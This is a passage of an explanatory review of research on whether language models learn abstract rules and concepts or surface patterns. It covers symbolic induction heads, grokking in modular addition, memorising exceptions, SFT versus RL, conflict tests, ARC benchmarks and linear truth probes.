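In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compute the role of each token. At the second "cup", such a head attends to the first "cup" and retrieves its position in the example, with little information about the word itself. The result represents something like "this is the A item". In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the last item of each complete example. That item was an A item both times, so they predict that an A item comes next. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" copy the A item of the incomplete example, which is "tin".

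To test this account, the researchers replaced part of the model's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on another, a technique known as activation patching. They compared prompts like these:

| | First example | Second example | Incomplete example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup fish cup | road lamp road | tin moon | tin |
| ABB | fish cup cup | lamp road road | moon tin | tin |

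In both prompts, the complete examples end in the same words and the right answer is the same. If the activity at the second "cup" represented only the word, moving it from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt would change nothing. If it represents the word's role, the model should start to follow ABB and answer "moon".

The researchers measured how far each replacement moved the model towards the predicted answer. Suppose the predicted answer was "moon", and the model scored "tin" at 12 and "moon" at 9 before the replacement, then 10 and 11 afterwards. The score for "moon" minus the score for "tin" would have risen from −3 to +1, an effect of 4. In the early layers, the effect was concentrated at the last item of each complete example, where the first stage should take place. In the middle layers, it was concentrated at the end of the prompt, where the second stage should take place.

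For the third stage, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule and swapped only the last two words, so that the right answers were "tin" and "moon". Replacing activity at the end of the prompt now changed the answer mainly when done in the late layers, which suggests that the model had by then turned the role back into a word.

Yang and colleagues also switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off heads with small effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, since heads' scores on the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.13).

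This is strong evidence that the model uses a token's role, and not only its identity. The roles are not perfectly abstract, however, because the outputs of the first two types of head also contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The patching experiments used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and choosing between two patterns is a very simple form of reasoning.

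### From memorised cases to a rule

Researchers looked for these heads in Llama3-70B only after it had finished training, but in smaller networks they have watched a rule replace a list. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks sometimes began to generalise long after they had memorised their training examples, and called this "grokking". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happened inside one such network.

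Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the training set contained 30 percent of them, about 3,830. The network had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the training set, but still failed on the other pairs. Its errors on those did not fall sharply until somewhere between 9,000 and 14,000 passes.

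By then the network was using trigonometry. It had learned to represent each number a as a position on a circle, by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It combined two numbers with the standard identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. These give the position of a + b, and going past 113 simply means going round the circle again. The network then scored every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

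With a single circle and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network instead used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores, so the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The change was less sudden than the test results suggested. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that errors on new pairs fell sharply as those answers faded. They attributed this to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. Once the network answers all the training pairs correctly, the examples change the weights little, but weight decay continues. A list needs more weight for every pair it stores, whereas the trigonometric method handles all pairs with the same weights,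 so a network that uses it can answer equally well with smaller weights.

In the experiments, networks trained without weight decay did not grok. The amount of data also mattered, because a longer list takes larger weights to store. When the training set included a large enough share of the pairs, the long delay before generalisation disappeared.

### Rules with exceptions

A pressure that removes memorised cases is useful for learning addition, which has no exceptions. But a network learning English verbs needs both a rule, which turns "jump" into "jumped", and a list of exceptions, which turns "go" into "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when a network can hold both.

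In their model, each input is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden rule labels it +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. A share ε of the training examples are "facts", which have random labels instead. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the label of every fact it has seen.

A linear classifier, which has one weight per input number, cannot both learn the hidden rule and fit the facts well. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule, and adjusting its few weights to fit the facts would distort the rule.

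A network with far more weights than it needs for the rule can do better. Farné and colleagues studied learners that compare a new input with every training example and combine the examples' labels, giving more influence to similar ones. One measure of similarity they analysed is

K(r) = m₁² × r + m₂² × r²,

where r is the overlap between two inputs, which is about 1 for an input and itself, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the two terms. With 1,000 numbers per input, two random inputs typically overlap by only about 0.03. The first term then gives each training example a small influence on a new input, and over thousands of examples these influences add up to an estimate of the rule. In the second term, r² is only about 0.001 for different inputs but 1 for an exact match. It can therefore store the label of a particular fact while hardly affecting the answers to new inputs.

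The best balance depends on how many facts there are. For one standard way of training, the learner recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as this method can when

m₁/m₂ = 1/√[π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1].

This ratio is 1.03 if 10 percent of the examples are facts, 0.83 if 20 percent are, and 0.44 if half are. With 10 percent facts and about 2.2 examples per input number, such a learner gets 20.8 percent of new cases wrong. The best possible method gets 20.1 percent wrong, so perfect recall adds little error here. The relative gap grows with more data, because quadrupling the examples eventually halves this learner's error rate but cuts the best possible rate to a quarter.

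If the first term is too strong for the number of facts, the learner needs a penalty on large weights to apply the rule as well as possible, and that penalty makes it forget some of the facts. Weight decay is such a penalty, so a setting that helps a network find a rule may also make it forget genuine exceptions.

The calculation assumes random inputs and a fixed measure of similarity. To test networks that learn their own features, Farné and colleagues used 6,144 small photographs. Cats and dogs had correct labels, and 1,228 cars had random ones. They trained a four-layer convolutional network and then refitted only its last step with different penalties. The version that best distinguished new cats from new dogs still gave every car its assigned label. With random, untrained features, the best version got many of the car labels wrong. But the cars looked nothing like the animals, so the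 network could have learned to treat them separately. That is harder with exceptions such as "go" that look like ordinary cases.

### Broad rules before narrow ones

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found that a transformer learned the broadest patterns first, whereas grokking suggests that networks learn cases first and rules later. They trained it on an artificial language in which every sentence contained a word from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. A filler word at the beginning or end prevented the network from relying on fixed positions.

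Categories P and Q each contained two middle-sized groups, and each of those contained two narrow ones. Only words from the matching narrow group of Q could follow a word from a given narrow group of P. The researchers saved the network every 1,000 steps and examined how its representations of the words clustered.

| Step of training | Groups the network had separated |
|---|---|
| 24,000 | P and Q as wholes |
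| 69,000 | The middle-sized groups |
| 134,000 | The narrow groups |

At step 24,000, the network treated all the words in Q alike. It was overgeneralising, like a child who says "goed" instead of "went", and later training narrowed its categories.

Something similar happens with real English. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a small version of GPT-2 through 400,000 steps of training. They compared verbs such as "give", which tend to come before "to the" and a recipient, with verbs such as "go", which come before "to the" and a place. The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 steps before they began to differ between verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. The differences between classes peaked by step 3,000 at the latest, while those between verbs within a class kept growing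 until the end of training.

Jian and Manning checked whether this order simply reflected the text by counting which words occurred near each verb. As the amount of text grew, these counts separated individual verbs first and the classes only later. The same data can therefore lead to either order, depending on the learner.

The two orders are compatible because the studies compare different things. Networks memorise cases before they learn a rule in grokking, and they learn a broad rule before narrower ones in the artificial language. A network seems to learn first whatever reduces its errors fastest. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Saxe and Sodhani, who found that networks tend to learn a solution faster when many cases share it, because more examples push the network towards it.

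Suppose each main category of the artificial language had 40 words. Ignoring filler words, knowing only that a Q word came next would narrow a network's options from 160 words to 40. Knowing the middle-sized group would narrow them to 20, and knowing the narrow group to 10. Prediction error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word. The first step lowers this error by ln 4, or 1.39, and each later step by only ln 2, or 0.69. The broad categories therefore offer the largest gain, and because they apply to every sentence, the network also gets the most practice with them.

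Addition modulo 113 offers no such early gain, because knowing one of the two numbers leaves all 113 answers equally likely. A network has to combine both numbers correctly before the rule is of any use, and with fewer than 4,000 training pairs it can memorise the answers first.

### Imitation and reward

Developers of language models can also choose what the training rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game in which a player combines the values of four cards to make 24.

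During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions gave the new values. A king, a jack and two fives then make 24 (13 + 11 + 5 − 5), but a player who still counts both picture cards as 10 gets only 20 from the same sum. Before the main training, the model solved 11.5 percent of hands with the new values. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0 percent, and imitation lowered it to 3.4 percent. In a navigation task with changed turning commands, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, and imitation reduced it to 1.3 percent.

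The title overstates the result for the card game, where the gain from reinforcement learning was only 3.5 percentage points. The reward itself cannot explain the difference, because while every picture card counted as 10, the rules "a king is worth 10" and "a king is worth what the instructions give" earned the same rewards and matched the same example answers.

The explanation may be that reinforcement learning does less damage to an existing ability to follow instructions, because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. In support of this, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model forgot depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning tended to move them less.

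*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) challenged the comparison on the same card game and traced much of imitation's failure to training instructions that never changed. When the instructions varied, a model could no longer succeed by ignoring them, and imitation generalised well to new instructions. When the example answers also included worked reasoning, imitation matched or exceeded reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice between imitation and reward matters less than whether the examples distinguish the general rule from the narrow one.

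### Conditions that favour a rule

The most direct evidence on variety comes from Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). They trained new networks on the ABA and ABB patterns, changing one condition at a time. To test whether a network used an abstract role, they calculated the average difference between its internal activity on ABA and ABB examples. They then added this difference to the network's activity on a new prompt and counted how often it switched to the other pattern's answer. The table shows this "flip rate".

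| What varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Different patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed on new prompts. With 100 tokens and two patterns, they answered new prompts correctly, but their flip rate was only 5 percent. The low flip rate showed that they were not yet using an abstract role, which could not have been seen from their correct answers alone.

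Li and Webb also used some tokens only as A items and others only as B items. A network could then learn a shortcut such as "if the third token is an A token, repeat the fourth". When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98 percent to nearly zero, although accuracy on prompts of the same kind stayed close to perfect. With 100 tokens, these networks failed when the test swapped the tokens' roles.

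The pressure towards simple solutions need not come from weight decay. Li and Webb trained networks on 50 or 100 tokens without it. These networks began with a method based on token statistics, but their flip rate rose sharply after much longer training. The cause of this delayed change is unclear, because Li and Webb did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may also discourage fragile solutions.

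The architecture mattered surprisingly little. A fully connected network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for a transformer. This does not contradict the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, because the test tokens came from the same vocabulary as the training tokens. With 5 million training prompts, four different tokens in each and a vocabulary of 10,000, each token appeared in about 2,000 prompts. No input unit therefore stayed off throughout training, as the one for "wo" does in Marcus's argument. With enough variety in its training data, even a fully connected network can apply a rule to new combinations of familiar tokens, but applying the rule to tokens absent from training still requires an architecture that can compare and copy its inputs.

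## How can one tell a learned concept from a surface pattern?

Some of Li and Webb's networks completed new prompts correctly without using an abstract role, and the researchers discovered this only by altering the networks' internal activity. Outsiders can't do that with most commercial models, so they have to rely on the answers. The usual method is to find or build cases in which a surface cue and the concept lead to different answers, and see which the system follows. Pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin tested whether systems followed texture or shape, and negated sentences can be used in the same way to test for a concept of truth.

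### Making the cue and the concept disagree

Suppose a system answers yes/no questions. The cue and the concept lead to the same answer in ordinary cases and to opposite answers in conflict cases.

| What the system follows | Right in ordinary cases | Right in conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | 100% | 100% |
| The cue | 100% | 0% |
| The cue 30% of the time, otherwise the concept | 100% | 70% |
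| Neither (it guesses) | 50% | 50% |

A system must follow the cue consistently to score near zero on conflict cases, so that score is as informative as a perfect one. A score near 50 percent could come from guessing or from following the cue half the time, and the score on ordinary cases distinguishes these two explanations.

A high score is evidence that the system isn't relying on the cue the tester had in mind, but it may be relying on another. For example, a rule that reverses its answer once for every "not" passes a test made of simple negations, though it depends only on words. A system that guesses gets ten conflict cases all right about once in a thousand tries, so a small test can reject guessing, but even a large test can't reject a rule that agrees with the concept on every case. The system may also have seen the test cases, or close copies of them, in training.

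Low scores can mislead as well. A system may have the concept and then misread a picture or make a slip in applying it.

### Wings and passengers

Clean conflict cases are scarce for some concepts. "Airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" are both generally true, but people treat them differently. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues call wings a principled property, which airplanes have because they are airplanes, and passengers a merely statistical property, which airplanes usually happen to have. Both sentences have the same grammatical form, so some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn the distinction by association.

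The surface cue here is how common a property is. Principled properties, which are part of what makes something the kind of thing it is, tend to be more common than other properties, so a system that tracked only how often things go together could appear to distinguish the two. But a property can be common without being principled. Nearly all airliners have seatbelts, just as nearly all have wings, yet seatbelts are not part of what makes something an airplane.

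Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models can learn the distinction from text. They collected 208 general statements and had 84 people rate them from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and 2.6 when the sentence began "because they are airplanes". For "airplanes have passengers", the same change lowered the average from 1.8 to 0.6.

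People also rated how common each property was. The researchers used these ratings in a regression to estimate whether truth ratings still separated principled from statistical properties when prevalence was held equal. The "because" ratings separated them almost as well as before.

Six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, did not pass this test. Their representations of a word such as "airplanes" were closer to those of its principled properties than to those of its statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for prevalence.

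GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions as people, rating each statement 15 times. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property (t = 2.05), while GPT-4's separated them clearly (t = 5.18). The t value is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty, and chance produces values beyond about 2 roughly one time in twenty. GPT-4's judgements of individual items also correlated better with people's (0.61, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5).

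The difference between the six older models and GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because the researchers compared representations in the older models but asked GPT-3.5 questions. People's estimates of prevalence are also imprecise, so the regression may not have removed the cue completely. Neither problem easily explains why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-3.5, since the researchers tested both in the same way. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model can in principle learn the distinction from language alone, although OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. Both models are now several generations old, so their limits are weak evidence about current models.

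### Nouns learned from pictures

A stronger design removes the cue instead of correcting for it. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) applies this design to grammatical number. In English text, words such as "is" and "are" or "this" and "these" constantly show whether a noun is singular or plural. A model that continues "the dogs" with "are" may therefore have learned a general category of plural nouns, or it may only have stored which verbs go with "dogs".

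The researchers added two new words to the vocabularies of two small models that accept both text and images. They called the words "wug" and "wugs", but the models never saw these spellings and so could not use the final "s" as a clue. Each word began as random numbers, and the researchers adjusted only those numbers during training.

In the picture condition, a model saw newly generated images of imaginary creatures. Images of one creature came with captions such as "Look at the wug", and images of several came with "Look at the wugs". The captions were otherwise identical, so only the pictures showed the number. The text condition had no pictures, and sentences such as "The wugs run" indicated the number instead. Each word had only 15 training examples.

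The models then had to choose the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The tiny wug near the dogs jumps" and "The tiny wug near the dogs jump". The noun closest to the verb differed in number from the subject, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong sentence. The test had 2,800 pairs, with up to three such distracting nouns per sentence. Both models did significantly better than chance at every level of difficulty, whether they had learned the words from pictures or from text. They were less accurate than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as the number of distracting nouns increased.

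To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers averaged the representations of 500 singular nouns and, separately, those of their plurals. The line between the two averages runs from singular to plural. During training, "wug" moved towards the singular end and "wugs" towards the plural end. In the smaller model, the words moved about twice as far when it learned from pictures as when it learned from text.

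The researchers also ran causal tests, because a word's representation can move in the right direction without that direction affecting the model's choice of verb. Before adding the new words, they used four methods to find internal activity that controls verb agreement with familiar nouns. The simplest adds or subtracts the average difference in activity between singular and plural subjects, much as Li and Webb did with ABA and ABB.

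Studdiford and Misra measured how far such a change shifted the odds between two verb forms. For example, if "jumps" was nine times as likely as "jump" before the change and a third as likely afterwards, the odds shifted by a factor of 27, whose natural logarithm is 3.3. Changes found with familiar nouns generally shifted the verb after the new nouns too. They found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and those learned from text.

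This is good evidence for a general category, because no sentence had paired either picture-taught word with a singular or plural verb. It does not show that the category arose without word statistics, because the models had already built it from a great deal of text and many captioned images before they learned the new words. The study also covers only English and two models from one family, with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

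### Instructions that oppose familiar patterns

A tester can also design a task in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models without giving any example of the output. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to test the strong sense of the phrase, that a language model only reproduces surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together.

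One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might produce these pairs just because they appear in the prompt, so the researchers compared three requests. The first was for an ordinary English story. The second listed the letter pairs but was still for ordinary English. In the third, the researchers described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the median share of an output's letter pairs that were on the list.

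| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

For GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen, listing the pairs had a small effect, but asking for the new language had a very large one, so echoing the prompt cannot explain the stories these models wrote. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, used the pairs about as rarely when asked for the new language as when it had only seen them listed. Llama's figures come from its raw outputs, while the other models' figures exclude stray English text.

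The models also had uneven success on the other tasks. One language required a second, irrelevant verb marked with the ending "-qw". All five models produced double verbs, but only some marked about half of their verbs, as the rule required. When the instructions emphasised that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, all five chose less similar pairs.

In a translation task, every model came closer to the right answer than random strings did, and some gave it exactly. In a harder version, where the prompt and the answer shared no characters, only some models beat random strings, although some answers were again exactly right.

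A model can beat a random string by getting a few pieces right. The exact translations are better evidence because they require several unusual rules at once. The models are unlikely to have memorised these translations. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

These results count against the strong parrot hypothesis, which a single clear counterexample would refute. They provide less evidence about learning from examples, because the instructions stated the rules explicitly.

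### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a solver can discover a rule for itself. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

In one puzzle, each grid contains several objects at different heights, and the transformation removes the top and bottom ones. A solver has to see groups of coloured cells as objects and compare their positions, ignoring their colours and shapes. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that even recognising an object can depend on context. A solver is very unlikely to guess the answer by luck, because the largest grids, with 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, allow 10⁹⁰⁰ different answers. Every puzzle also has its own rule, so a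 solver cannot learn the rule by counting what happened in earlier puzzles.

Early language models were poor at this. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people scored 91 percent and GPT-4 25 percent on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles grouped by concept. After models caught up on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, its makers released ARC-AGI-2, which combines rules in more complex ways. Individual people averaged 60 percent on it, while panels of experts solved every task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

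ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for little more than a year. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in this year's competition and the best reached 91.25 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not subject to the competition's limits, scored 95.8 percent in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

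ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score also depends on efficiency. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level, up to a limit of 1.15, and later levels count for more. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game as

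score = Σ l × min(1.15, (h_l/a_l)²) / Σ l,

where l is the number of the level. The upper sum covers completed levels and the lower one covers all levels, and the score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a system plays a game with three levels. It matches the human pace on level 1, takes twice as many actions as a person on level 2, and fails level 3. It scores (1 + 2 × 0.25)/6, or 25 percent.

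Results depend heavily on how the model keeps track of a long game. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at release | under 1% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
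| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores and adds that the model used fewer actions than the typical tested person on 96 percent of levels. Mowshowitz quotes both November scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that the setup was important, describing the same two changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

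The adapted setup gives the model a better memory but no information about the rules of the game. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. The gap of 30 points or more between setups therefore probably reflects memory more than abstraction.

How recent systems solve the games is also informative. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules in its own shorthand. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, although nobody had trained it on the test games.

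Gary Marcus, who led the original infant rule experiments, has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive and feels vindicated by its explicit rules, but says the key unknown is how robust this ability is.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state their rule as well as give the answer. They gave the 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or did not fit them.

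One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle, which is the rule a person wrote. In the text version of the puzzle, digits stood for the colours. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often, sort them by size and take the second smallest. Although the digits are arbitrary, this rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer to the test.

o3 solved 76 percent of the puzzles when they were given as text. People, who saw them as pictures, solved 73 percent on their first attempt. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The share was also about 27 percent for Gemini, and about 19 percent for Claude.

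The comparison with people is less certain than these numbers suggest. The researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave with their right answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26 percent. People also had no digits to mislead them, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts with the text version.

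A model may not have used the rule it stated. The researchers checked, and the answer matched the stated rule in more than 90 percent of the cases they examined. However, when they gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, only a little over half of the rules received the same classification every time. The percentages therefore describe a general tendency rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

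When the puzzles were shown as pictures rather than text, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. Even with programming tools, o3 gave the right grid for only 29 percent of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule for 40 percent. Gemini's figures were 6 and 24 percent. The models often identified the concept but failed to produce the right grid, for example because they misjudged its size.

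The researchers also ran a small conflict test on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every rule about objects unchanged. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another, so the model still solved most of the puzzles without the digits. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 fell from about 23 percent to between 13 and 17 percent. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits, though strings of punctuation may also be harder to read accurately.

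No one seems to have repeated the full analysis of stated rules on newer models. However, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could use a rule in several ways. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, make up a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

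On 400 public puzzles, the models answered the ordinary question correctly 63 to 89 percent of the time, but succeeded at all five uses for only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles, they succeeded at all five for only 1 to 8 percent.

Part of this drop comes from requiring success at every use. A model that succeeded at each use 90 percent of the time, independently, would succeed at all five only 59 percent of the time. A fairer comparison retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. Testing five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, modestly more than the 20.2 percent for five attempts at a single use.

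The researchers also report that models contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only about a fifth of the time. But a right program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The model also had to work out the rule again in a separate conversation each time it used it, so it may have found the right rule in one conversation and a different one in another.

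Near misses give a clearer result. Some of the faulty pairs came from people who had misunderstood a puzzle or made a subtle error. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47 and 71 percent of these pairs as correct, a much higher rate than for most pairs corrupted by a computer. A few of the pairs made by people may have fitted another rule consistent with the examples.

Testing a rule on more cases can also show that it is only partial. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1 percent of the puzzles. It therefore seems to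 have had a reliable rule for some puzzles, but for many others it had only a partial rule or applied a rule unreliably.

It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 percent) and much worse on puzzles about sameness and difference (36 percent) or counting (33 percent). These results come from models much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show what the strongest systems can do.

A much smaller network that the researchers trained from scratch did much better with more examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2 percent of the puzzles when it had three examples of each, and in 58 percent when it had 24, which was more than any of the language models managed with three. Extra examples give a network more training data, but they also rule out more of the narrow rules that happen to fit the first three.

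The researchers also looked for shared concepts inside Qwen3.5-27B. They measured how often its representation of a puzzle was closer to that of another puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. The highest figure in any layer was 73 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. It fell only to 72 percent when they compared puzzles that looked alike. A similar comparison based on visible features alone gave 60 percent.

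The model therefore groups puzzles by what has to happen to the objects as well as by how the grids look. But the researchers did not alter these representations to see whether the answers changed, unlike Yang and colleagues, who did this for the roles in ABA and ABB patterns. So it is unknown whether the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

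## Do language models generalise by what is true?

A language model can represent something without using it, so whether it generalises by truth depends on three questions. Does it represent whether a sentence is true? Do its answers depend on that representation? And when it trains on new text, does it learn true claims more readily than false ones? On current evidence, models represent truth in some form, and fine-tuning can teach them to base their answers on that representation, but whether a claim is true has surprisingly little influence on how readily they learn it.

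### Linear probes

The probes that researchers use to look for truth are mostly linear. A linear probe takes a model's representation of a sentence at one layer, usually at the last token, multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d.

h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the representation, each minus its average over the training sentences, and w₁ to w_d are the weights. The probe gives the sentence a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of being true, so a score z of 0 means 50 percent, 2 means 88 percent and −2 means 12 percent. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of representations. If true and false sentences separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction.

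*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared sentences with and without a final full stop. Without one, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, such as "star" or "planet" in a sentence about the Sun, and a probe can partly rely on recognising that word. Adding a full stop makes the last token the same in the true and false sentences, so any difference between their representations at that token must come from what the model has computed.

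A common measure of a probe's success is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while a probe that scores every true sentence above every false one gets 1, and a probe that does the reverse gets 0.

### Why probes reverse on negated sentences

Poulis and colleagues found that some probes trained only on plain sentences get negated ones backwards. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this with two directions in a model's representations, a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive direction. They recorded the representations of true and false sentences on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, along with their negated versions. Each representation was roughly the average for its topic plus a step along each direction.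 True sentences always lay on the same side along the general truth direction, but true plain and true negated sentences lay on opposite sides along the polarity-sensitive one.

If the topic's average is subtracted, a probe's score under this account is

score = t(a + pb),

where t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The numbers a and b measure how strongly the probe responds to the general and the polarity-sensitive direction. With a = 1 and b = 2, the four Paris sentences get these scores:

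| Sentence | t | p | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −3 | false |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | true |

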